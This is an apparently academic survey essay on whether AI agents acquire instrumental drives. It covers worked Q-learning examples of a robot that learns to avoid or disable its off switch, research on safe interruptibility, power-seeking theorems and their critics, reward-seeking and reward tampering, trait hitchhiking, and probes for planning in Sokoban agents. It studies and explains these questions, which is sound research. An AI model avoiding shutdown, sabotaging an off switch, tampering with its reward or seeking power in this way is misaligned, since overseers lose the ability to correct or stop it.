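The pressure Grace describes is plausible for an agent that already makes some forecasts. But an agent that reforms itself to serve its goals already has an instrumental drive, Omohundro's drive toward self-improvement. The blue-minimizing robot could not reform itself this way, because it never compares its present program with a better one. Only a designer or a training process could reform such a machine.

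Another critic argued that because reinforcement learning usually grades agents on what happens later, it will eliminate strategies that run around in circles, even if someone could write down a peculiar utility function that fits them. A reader replied that this is a good argument, but a different one. It has to show that an agent cares about outcomes, perhaps because of how people train it, and then that agents that care about outcomes seek power. Consistency alone doesn't show that an agent cares about outcomes. Shah himself expects that people will probably build goal-directed AI, and said he had come to expect this more as deep reinforcement learning began to look more promising.

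*There are no coherence theorems* goes further than Shah by denying that theorems of the required kind exist. Either way, the theorems do not refute the argument about reactive policies. They do not support it either, because Shah's result does not determine what kind of AI people will build.

One reply to Shah resembles Ginsberg's case against universal plans. Storing an arbitrary policy would take a table larger than the universe, so any AI that people can build must have some structure, and that structure may involve goals. Shah answered that the randomly twitching robot is easy to build. Chapman's Blockhead is a better counterexample because its 152 gates did something useful. A policy that computes nothing about a goal can still be compact if its author found a good procedure.

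### What reward does to a policy

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, applied the distinction to reinforcement learning. He argues that reward changes an agent by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and he objects to textbooks' frequent description of the agent as trying to maximize reward. In a note added in 2023, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

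Turner's example is a robot that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press might strengthen a rule such as "if the trash detector is active near the center of view, grab". Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes. Turner expects that it wouldn't seize the button and press it all day, even though it could, because no thoughts about pressing the button came before the earlier rewards, so training never strengthened any.

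According to the most serious reply, a policy that understands its situation well will earn more by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to finish the task, so training will gradually favor seeking reward. Turner responds that training also selects for everything that goes along with reward. If the robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects just as strongly as seeking reward. But this holds only while the three coincide. If the person sometimes presses the button when the trash is merely out of sight under a rug, a policy that predicts button presses will outscore one that clears up trash. Training does favor seeking reward in such cases, as the critics say, but Turner is right that selection pressure alone doesn't determine what training will produce, since evolution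 exerted similar pressure and didn't produce animals that try to maximize their fitness.

Turner has since conceded that he overlooked the text about reward that language models are trained on before reinforcement learning begins. Because of that text, a model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still denies that reinforcement learning produces it by definition.

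Part of the 2022 essay relies on trained agents having instrumental drives, so it does not support the claim that they have none. Turner argues that an intelligent robot that cares about clearing trash would leave the button alone, because it would predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that cares about the button and leaves the trash where it is. His colleague Quintin Pope adds in a footnote that the robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values. Both predictions attribute instrumental drives to an agent that has no interest in reward.

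### Learned agents as bundles of heuristics

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets out the fullest version of the argument about reactive policies as it applies to learned agents, in order to answer it. The objection is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task, might not maximize anything. Model-free reinforcement learning may instead produce a collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that are each active only in certain contexts and compete to determine what the system does. Quick, habitual human decisions seem to work like this.

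A mail robot of this kind might have learned to head for the charger when its battery is low, head for the offices when there is a letter in its tray, and stop when someone is in the way. A hand reaching for its switch would trigger the habit of stopping. The robot might have a strong habit of recharging and still never try to secure the building's power supply, since nothing in the corridor triggers such behavior. These habits look much like Brooks's layers, except that the robot learned them through training.

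Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung first answer that "model-free" describes how training changes a policy and gives little information about how the finished policy works. A neural network trained this way may have learned to plan internally. If so, the argument's second premise is false of that network, even though nobody gave it a model or a search program. This is their strongest point because it replaces a question about definitions with one researchers can investigate by examining networks.

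They also expect AGI to plan because planning is far more flexible than habits tied to particular contexts. An AGI that can plan should recognize that power is useful, so the original argument would apply to it. This is reasonable but partly a matter of definition, since they list planning among the abilities that make something an AGI. The reasoning applies much less to a warehouse robot or a program that plays one game.

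Finally, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suppose that somebody builds an AGI that cannot plan at all. They argue that training keeps heuristics because they are useful, and that some useful heuristics may be ways of gaining power. They cite a theorem by Turner and colleagues that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, and suggest that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, perhaps out of learned habit. The general point is sound, because it describes a trained-in drive, but the support for it is weaker. A theorem about optimal policies doesn't show what imperfect training will find. As they acknowledge in a footnote, people who seized power might well have planned it.

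A reader of Shah's essay had earlier worked out a more mechanical example, after someone remarked that chess programs had become superhuman without ever shutting down other programs to get more memory. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Suppose the programmer forgets to limit how much memory the search can use. If a very broad search early in the game fills the memory, the operating system may shut down other programs to free some. The search can then examine more positions and win more often, so training reinforces broad early searches.

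AlphaZero does plan, but only about the board. In this hypothetical scenario, it would learn to take resources from other programs even though its forecasts would include neither those programs nor the extra memory. The scenario's author admitted that in some versions of the program, the network might not distinguish the benefit from noise. The scenario still shows how resource acquisition could arise without a derived drive.

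Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that systems that rely on heuristics rather than general planning may be less prone to extreme power-seeking. They say the same may be true of systems with limited goals, such as having fun tonight as opposed to maximizing pleasure, but that this still needs testing in complex environments. They list AI that follows heuristics instead of planning as a promising research direction, because it might reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making AI easier for people to misuse.

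They add that a powerful system with the wrong goals would be dangerous even if instrumental convergence were false, since people need very specific conditions to flourish. They compare such a system to superintelligent aliens on their way to Earth, whose intentions nobody can predict. Alexander's robot is a simpler example, since it has no drives but is a serious danger to anyone wearing a blue shirt.

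### Is convergence a fact about the world or about the agent?

Some defenders of instrumental convergence maintain that it doesn't depend on how an AI works. Zack Davis called it a fact about the space of possible plans. Rob Bensinger illustrated the idea in 2023 with a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious goal, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer. He expected that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. He thought the danger came from the task itself, because most plans powerful enough to succeed are dangerous.

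Turner disputed this in a later essay. He noted that Davis and Bensinger were making a claim about most plans that achieve one hard goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis is about most goals. He then argued that neither claim predicts what an AI will do until someone specifies how it selects plans. Suppose that one plan has a 90 percent chance of success but harms people, and that the best harmless plan has an 80 percent chance. An AI that selects purely for success will choose

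p* = argmax P(success | p)

which is the harmful plan. An AI that first rejects harmful plans will choose the other one and accept a lower chance of success. The ten-point gap is a fact about the world. Whether an AI will accept that cost depends on the AI.

One commenter objected to Turner's word for this, "psychology", because his definition covers anything that makes some policies more likely than others, including a simple ban on unsafe actions. Another thought the claim about most plans could still be a good first explanation, by analogy with gas in two connected containers. Nearly every arrangement of the particles leaves some on each side, which explains well enough why a person who closes the opening won't trap nearly all the gas on one side, even though a device that tracked the particles could. Turner replied that the explanation still depends on how people generate the programs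 and isn't a property of the space of programs itself.

Turner's conclusion supports the argument that reactive policies lack derived drives, since a policy that never compares plans has no preference for the ones most likely to succeed. But a designer or a training program selected the policy, usually for how well it performed, and that selection can favor self-preservation just as an agent's own planning can. If most of the policies that deliver a great many letters also keep the robot away from its off switch, a training program that rewards deliveries is likely to produce a policy that avoids the switch, without the robot having to work out why avoiding it helps.

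## 2016 to 2026: how training can put instrumental behavior into a policy that does not plan

A learning robot can come to avoid its off switch by adjusting a few stored numbers. Suppose the mail robot starts each run at a fork in the corridor and earns 10 points when it reaches the offices. Each step on the way multiplies the value of those points by 0.9. The short route takes four steps, but the second leads onto a square where a switch has a 50% chance of stopping the robot for the rest of the run. The other route takes six steps and has no switch, but the robot is told none of this.

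### Learning the detour

The robot keeps one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each square s. All the numbers start at zero. After a step from s to a new square s′, the robot moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward a target:

target = 0.9 × the highest Q(s′, a′) among the actions a′ available in s′

The offices count as 10, and a square where the switch has stopped the robot counts as 0. This method is Q-learning, a standard form of model-free reinforcement learning. In each square the robot usually takes the action with the highest stored value, but it sometimes acts at random, so it keeps trying both routes.

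The values build up backward from the goal. If each update covers half the distance to its target, the first successful run raises only the last step's value, from 0 to 4.5. The next run raises the previous step's value to about 2, because that step now leads to a square with an action worth 4.5. After several more runs, the increases reach the fork. Some runs continue after the step onto the switch square and raise that step's value, while others end there and lower it. With small updates, the value settles near the average.

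| Steps left to the offices | Stored value, short route | Stored value, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | 5.31 |
| 5 | – | 5.90 |
| 4 | 3.28 | 6.56 |
| 3 (onto the switch square, on the short route) | 3.65 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

At the fork, the robot compares the first number in each column:

short route: 0.5 × 10 × 0.9⁴ = 3.28

detour: 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31

The learner takes the detour. This is a trained-in drive, because avoiding the switch helps it deliver mail and training reinforced the avoidance for that reason. A planner with a map of the corridor would make the same choice by predicting that the switch might stop it. The learner has only a low number stored for one of its actions, and no record that a switch exists.

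A value of 5.31 is in a sense a prediction, because it estimates how many discounted points usually follow that action. But the robot doesn't need the values after training. An engineer could replace them with a list of the best direction in each square, much like one of Schoppers's universal plans, and the robot would still go around the switch.

The same arithmetic applies to more alarming behavior. If the detour is replaced by a button that disables the off switch, and reaching the button adds two steps to the short route, the trip still takes six steps and is worth 5.31. The robot therefore learns to press the button, and an onlooker would see it sabotage its off switch before starting work.

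### When somebody moves the switch

Suppose somebody moves the switch to the third square of the detour after training has produced these values. The detour is now worth 2.66 and the short route 6.56, but the stored values are still 5.31 and 3.28. The robot keeps taking the detour, where the switch stops it half the time, and keeps avoiding the switch's old square, which is now harmless. A planner that knew the switch's new position would change routes on its next run.

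If the robot is still learning, it corrects itself slowly. Updates have to carry the lower value back from the switch to the fork, and the robot changes routes only when the detour's value there falls below 3.28. If each update moved a value a tenth of the way to its target and results matched the averages exactly, this would take about 40 runs, and the switch would stop the robot in about 20 of them. Occasionally trying the short route at random could speed up the change by showing that the route is now safe. If the engineers ended learning before they installed the robot, it will never adapt.

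Moving the switch therefore distinguishes a trained-in drive from a derived one, although the two produce the same behavior until the switch is moved. The test works so cleanly here because the robot's program treats each square as unrelated to the others. A neural network trained with switches in many places might have learned to steer around anything that looks like one. If so, it would avoid the moved switch on the first attempt, still without predicting anything.

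### Interruptions that leave no trace

An engineer can prevent this drive by changing what the robot learns from. If the robot discards the update whenever the switch stops it, all its remaining records of the switch square continue to the offices. The value of the short route at the fork then rises to 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56, which is higher than the other route's 5.31, so the robot walks onto the switch square as it would if the switch could not stop it.

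Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong formally defined this idea in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. From these interruptions the robot learns that going outside brings little reward, so it stays indoors even in good weather. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a period when an operator chooses the robot's actions. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if such periods do not change the behavior it eventually learns.

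Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning already has this property, provided that the agent keeps exploring and the interruptions leave it enough opportunities to learn. Suppose an operator freezes the robot on the switch square by making it stand still. Q-learning values that square by the best action available there, which is to move on, and that action is still worth 8.10 despite the freeze. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot actually took next. Standing still is worth much less, so every freeze lowers the value of stepping onto the square, and Sarsa can learn to take the detour. They also showed that a small change to Sarsa removes the problem.

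Q-learning did learn to avoid the switch in the first example, because there the stop ended the run and was recorded as a zero, as if it were part of the world, like a hole in the floor. Whether the same learning rule produces the drive therefore depends on how the engineers record an interruption. Foresight does not explain the difference, since no version of the robot looks ahead.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, includes a small test of safe interruptibility. An agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal, and one tile on the way has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the run. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. The agent learns from a reward that makes pressing the button worthwhile, but it is also graded on a hidden score that favors walking straight down the corridor. Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning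 agents, A2C and Rainbow, on this and their other test worlds and concluded that neither solved them satisfactorily. Safe interruptibility also removes only one reason to avoid the interruption tile. A robot could still learn to avoid it because the floor there is slippery.

### Counting rewards

The detour is the best route for one particular reward. Alex Turner and colleagues asked what is best across many different rewards in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of their model. The world has a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and an optimal policy is one that collects as much discounted reward as possible. The power of a state s is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards that might apply:

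Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount (0.9 for the mail robot), V*(s) is the most reward any policy can collect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should measure only what the agent can still influence.

In a small example of the formula, the robot's first move takes it either into a closet, where somebody switches it off permanently, or into an office with two desks. It can never leave the office, but at each step it can stay at its desk or move to the other one. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 points a step are assigned at random to the closet and the two desks, one to each. The closet's reward averages 2, so the formula gives the closet a power of 2. In the office, the robot can settle at the better desk. The desks are equally likely to hold 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, so the better one averages about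 2.67, which is the power of being at either desk.

Turner and colleagues proved two theorems about such cases. Suppose that the futures open to an agent in one state include a relabeled copy of those open to it in another, as the office includes a copy of the closet. Then the first state has at least as much power as the second for most rewards. "Most" here means that, across all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the first state does better in at least as many as the second does. The second theorem says that a move into the larger region is also optimal at least as often, as long as the agent can't reach either region in some other way. In the robot's case, with a discount of 0.9, going into the office is optimal in four of the six shuffles and going into the closet in two.

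A model often represents shutdown as a state that leads only to itself, like the closet, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most rewards in this sense. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that for agents that care almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones, "optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources" at the expense of other agents.

Both theorems apply to policies regardless of how they are computed. If entering the office is optimal, then a planner that works this out, a learner with the right stored values and a printed list of directions all implement the same optimal policy. The theorems therefore apply to reactive policies as much as to planners, and the fact that a machine doesn't plan is no reason to expect it to leave its off switch alone. However, the theorems don't cover derived drives, and they apply only to a policy that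 is already optimal, which training may never produce.

### From optimal policies to trained ones

Later work tried to close that gap. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that similar tendencies hold for many suboptimal ways of making decisions, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them toward different outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered training directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals that fit the rewards it received in training. These goals agree about the training situations but can differ about states the agent has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramár prove that when the agent faces a new situation where it can either shut down or keep running, it is likely to avoid shutting down.

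The result relies heavily on the assumption that the agent has learned a goal and pursues it successfully in new surroundings. The robot with stored values does not meet this condition, because in a square it has never visited, all its values are zero and it moves at random, however well it has learned to avoid the switch elsewhere. The result applies much better to planners and to any networks that generalize as a planner would.

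Thorstad describes an experiment in which Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Training had reinforced collecting keys because it helped the agent open chests, and the habit persisted where it no longer helped. A planner that wanted to open chests would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough. Training had instead given this agent a drive to acquire resources beyond what the original task could justify.

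Thorstad considers such cases weak evidence about advanced AI because they involve very simple systems. He points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and reports that GPT-4o did so when he asked. But as with Alexander's blue-minimizing robot, such knowledge doesn't affect behavior unless the rule that selects actions uses it. Thorstad's stronger point is that no known example of this kind comes close in scale to the takeover of humanity.

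### What the theorems leave open

That last point is part of a broader criticism. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case for catastrophe depends on the third. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Theorems about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown do not establish the third claim, and Turner and colleagues offer little argument to connect the two.

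This criticism is fair, and it applies even more strongly to policies that don't plan. The mail robot avoids one switch on one square. Its training would not extend that behavior to controlling the building's power supply unless the robot had controlled the power supply in some runs and scored better as a result.

Thorstad also invents a world called Dreamland to show that the counting is fragile. The mail robot's version replaces the closet with a dormitory of ten beds. The robot can move between the beds but can never leave, and every bed involves something harmless, such as counting sheep. If twelve different rewards are shuffled among the ten beds and two desks, the best one lands on a bed ten times out of twelve. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would now choose the dormitory, and designers could make a dangerous machine harmless by telling it about the beds. If a defender replies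 that a sensible agent would see that the beds are all much the same, then the number of states no longer matters, but the original argument about shutdown depended on that number.

A learner with stored values avoids the dilemma in a way that supports Thorstad's case against counting. If its training gives 10 points for reaching the offices and nothing for lying in bed, the stored value of entering the dormitory stays at zero whether there are ten beds or ten thousand. The behavior depends on what the designer rewards, not on how many states are available.

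Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so it doesn't help to know what it would do if they were shuffled. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raises the same objection under the name "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who choose the rewards, although we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make.

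The objection shows that the theorems should not be read as forecasts, but it does much less to weaken the case for trained-in drives, which does not depend on shuffled rewards. Most engineers who want mail delivered will reward deliveries, and a robot that is switched off delivers nothing. If the robot can avoid the switch in some runs, and the engineers record each stop as lost points, learning will favor avoidance under an ordinary reward. This argument depends on how people usually write tasks, so one can check whether it applies to a given system by looking at its training.

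The 2024 paper adds what it calls the wise fool problem. Arguments about AI takeover often assume a machine wise enough to defeat humanity, yet model it with simple reinforcement learning, which captures only a small part of human thought. The mail robot example avoids this objection only because the robot isn't wise. It has a drive but can't extend it to unfamiliar threats. Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, Thorstad warns that simple training can produce a network with complicated internal processes, so some machines trained this way may be less limited than the robot with its stored values.

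### How a habit spreads

The stored-value example covers one kind of learner. A more general account is based on how common a behavior becomes during training. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside an AI that influences its actions and that particular contexts can activate. On a view Betley quotes, these patterns gain or lose influence by selection, much as Turner's trash-grabbing rule grew stronger with each reward.

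Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this selection an exact formula. They call any measurable property of a system's responses a trait. Let s be the trait score of a response, and let T be the average score over all the responses that the system might give. A training step makes some responses more probable and others less, and ω is the new probability of a response divided by the old one. If the score of each response stays the same, the change in the average is

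ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when the responses that become more probable tend to have the trait. This is a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how much natural selection changes the average of a trait, such as height, in a population over one generation.

In this example, the mail robot has four equally likely runs. Two take the detour and reach the offices. The other two take the short route, and one reaches the offices while the switch stops the other. A training step multiplies the probability of each successful run by ω = 1.2 and that of the failed run by ω = 0.4. The trait is avoiding the switch, so s is 1 for the two detours and 0 for the other two runs. The average of ω × s is 0.6, the average of ω is 1 and the average of s is 0.5. The covariance is therefore 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of runs that avoid the switch rises from 50 to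 60 percent. The reward has no term for the switch, and the calculation is the same whether or not the robot plans.

A trait can also spread without contributing anything. If the detour happens to go past the kitchen, the share of runs that pass the kitchen also rises to 60 percent. Soubki and colleagues call this *hitchhiking* and compare it to the tail of the long-tailed widowbird. In a 1982 experiment, males with artificially lengthened tails mated more successfully, but there was no sign that tail length helped with the survival tasks the researcher tested. Hitchhiking complicates the search for trained-in drives, since a behavior that looks self-protective may have spread only because it accompanied something useful.

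The researchers first tested the formula on a policy that could not plan: a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions in response to each of 512 prompts. They gave some of the 8,192 prompt-action combinations a trait that had no effect on reward, and varied how closely it was correlated with the quality that did. Over repeated updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. The formula matched these changes very closely, as expected, because it is exact for a finite table.

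Training could not create the trait if no response in the table had it, because a robot that never happens to avoid the switch gives the training program nothing to reinforce. A robot may still learn to avoid the switch if some related behavior generalizes, but not if its policy is a simple table, which can't generalize.

Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the training run. They measured sycophancy by changing one wrong suggestion to another and recording how far the model's answers followed. The formula's estimates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy. This shows that the formula works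 for a real network, where one can only estimate its terms from samples. The experiment did not test self-preservation.

### Why varied training favors general habits

The formula describes what happens to a trait in one step, but not which traits will do best over long, varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, report checking it across different training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

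Training in varied buildings plausibly favors habits that help in all of them over habits that help in only one. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot for 1,000 runs in one building, where it helps to turn left at the potted fern and to avoid red panels, because the switches are on them. Both habits get 1,000 runs of reinforcement. If the engineers instead spread the runs evenly over ten buildings, all with red panels but only one with the fern, the fern habit gets 100 runs and the panel habit still gets 1,000. The panel habit gains this advantage only if what the robot learns about panels in one building carries over to the others.

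*Physics of RL*, a separate essay, uses its own toy model to examine that condition more closely. It sorts an agent's runs into those where the agent reasons about how to get reward and those where it relies on task-specific skills. Each approach improves with use, and some of the improvement transfers to other environments. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can become dominant because it starts out more successful or because it improves faster. Adding environments favors it further if, on average, it starts out more skilled and its improvement transfers at least as well as that of the task-specific skills. Under these assumptions, even an approach that is very rare at first can come to dominate if training is varied enough.

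The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that improving task-specific skills never makes reasoning about reward more successful. Some readers also doubted that generality makes reward-seeking special, since arithmetic generalizes well too. But the argument also applies beyond reward-seeking, and the essay names instrumental power-seeking as another pattern that could spread this way if it helped in enough training environments.

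The prediction also does not require such agents to think about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what will earn reward, from reward-hacking, where it earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. His example of reward-hacking without reward-seeking is a well-known agent trained to play a boat-racing game, which went around in circles collecting points and had no concept of reward. One reader of *Physics of RL* similarly distinguished foresight from interference with the reward signal. A policy without foresight might, by chance, tamper slightly with its own reward and get more of it. Training would strengthen the tampering, and after enough rounds the policy might reliably set its reward very high and stop anyone from changing it back.

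Evidence from large models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning and gave them documents about what the model's grader liked and what another authority liked. The later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the failure to replicate does not test the prediction about varied training. It does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a measurable preference for the grader.

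Varied training could also change the kind of policy that results. *Physics of RL* points out that an agent can in principle succeed by memorizing good actions for every training environment. Memorizing is feasible for one corridor with a fork, but the list of actions grows with every new building, as Ginsberg's tables grew with every new sensor. A habit such as avoiding red panels shortens the list, and so would a general ability to predict what a switch will do. Training that rewards strategies that work in every environment might therefore reinforce planning itself, and a robot that began with trained-in drives could then start to derive new ones.

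## 2018 to 2026: looking for planning inside trained networks

A trained neural network has no equivalent of Brooks's wiring diagram, which readers can use to check whether Allen planned. The network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, which the training program adjusted and nobody labeled. Researchers have therefore begun to look for planning inside the networks themselves.

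### Reading a plan, then changing it

When a network receives an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. A *probe* is a small separate program that a researcher trains to predict something from these activations. Suppose that the mail robot's policy is a network. A researcher records its activations at the start of thousands of runs, notes whether the robot later turned left or right at the fork, and trains a probe to predict the turn. A linear probe gives each answer k a score

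score(k) = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that answer. If g = (0.2, 0.9), w_left = (1, 0) and w_right = (0, 1), the scores are 0.2 for left and 0.9 for right, so the probe predicts a right turn.

A probe can predict a robot's behavior well even if the robot has no plan. For example, a robot might have a fixed rule that sends it to the charger when its battery falls below 15 percent. Its activations include the gauge reading, so a probe could learn that the robot will soon turn back when the battery is at 17 percent, even though nothing in the robot has predicted this. A probe might also compute the answer itself from information about the corridor. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and measuring how much worse it does.

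A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes too. In the example, the researcher adds w_left to g, which gives (1.2, 0.9), and the probe now predicts a left turn. If the robot turns left, the network was using this information to steer. If it still turns right, the information was probably a by-product.

Even a successful intervention shows only that the network stores a course of action and follows it. Allen's Pathplan module stored a destination, and overwriting that destination would have sent Allen somewhere else, but Allen never compared alternatives. Evidence of planning must also show that the network produced its course of action by predicting consequences.

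### Sokoban: a model-free agent that benefits from waiting

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Kirsh expected reaction to work where early moves do no irreversible harm. Moves in Sokoban can do such harm, so the puzzle is a good test of an agent without a built-in planner.

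Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained such an agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Their network, DRC, stores a set of numbers in memory for each square of the board. The best-studied version has three layers and runs them three times before every move. It learned from reward alone, without being given the rules or a search program.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 percent of new ordinary levels. A rival network with a built-in forward simulation of the game solved 84 percent. The researchers then made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This extra computing time raised their success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. The board didn't change during those steps, so a lookup table would not have benefited from them.

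Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by its effects: coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The definition used here might exclude such a network, because it defines planning as a way of choosing an action rather than a level of skill. The waiting experiment is a strong hint that DRC plans, but the extra steps might have helped for another reason, such as by giving information time to spread across the board.

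### Sending the agent the long way round

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the agent's plan in its activations. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each prediction was up, down, left, right or never. A probe that used only the activations for one square had 160 weights, and it did far better than a probe trained on the raw board.

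When the answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, when a route ran into an obstacle, the network replaced the route with a longer one that worked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became better predictors of what it eventually did.

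The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to squares on that route, and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the interventions with weights from untrained, random probes.

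| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Agent pushes the box the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls varied widely from one probe to another, but the trained probes did much better on average in every layer. The agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training when the probes began to read its routes accurately. This is good evidence that DRC stores a route and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates routes is weaker, because it consists of selected examples, and the researchers ran the interventions on simple levels they had made by hand.

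### Probes that predict but do not steer

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues did similar work at the same time on harder levels. Their copy of DRC solved 99.3 percent of ordinary levels and 76.6 percent of medium ones, and waiting six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. The probe for box movements predicted over 90 percent of them 50 steps ahead.

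Their results also show how misleading a probe can be. In the table below, the prediction score combines missed and false predictions, and 100 is perfect. "Average" is the percentage of interventions that changed the agent's action as intended. "Best case" counts an intervention as successful if it could produce any alternative move that didn't obviously ruin the level.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Average effect | Best case |
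|---|---|---|---|
| Where boxes will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Where the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |

Changing the agent's apparent list of which box to push next made almost no difference. A researcher who had only read the activations might have concluded that the agent kept such a list and followed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. The circles came mostly in the first five steps of a level, when a mistake does the most damage, and the route in the network's memory improved faster during them than at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than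 moving, the agents stood still instead of making many of the circles.

This pacing is instrumental behavior. The agent loses points by pacing but gains a small resource, computing time, which lets it find a better route and win more points later. Training probably instilled the pacing directly, rather than the agent deriving it from a prediction that waiting would help, since nobody has found a part of the network that makes such a prediction.

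### How the Sokoban network builds a route

In the 2024 study, the researchers could read a route from the network but found no sign that it held several routes at once or compared their values, so they concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) resolved much of this uncertainty in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights directly.

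A channel is a grid of activations with one number per square. The team found that many channels, the *path channels*, had a simple meaning. For example, if the "right" channel is active on a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way cut it by 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3 percent. Changing the box channels redirected the agent 86.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best earlier probe. Changing the channels that describe the agent's own path redirected it 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe.

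To build a route, the network first activates path channels next to the boxes and targets. Fixed patterns of weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy this activity from square to square, forward from each box and backward from each target. Weaker kernels extend the route around corners, so it goes straight where it can. At a wall, the activity becomes negative. The same kernels carry the negative values back along the route and erase the last part of it, which leaves room for another route.

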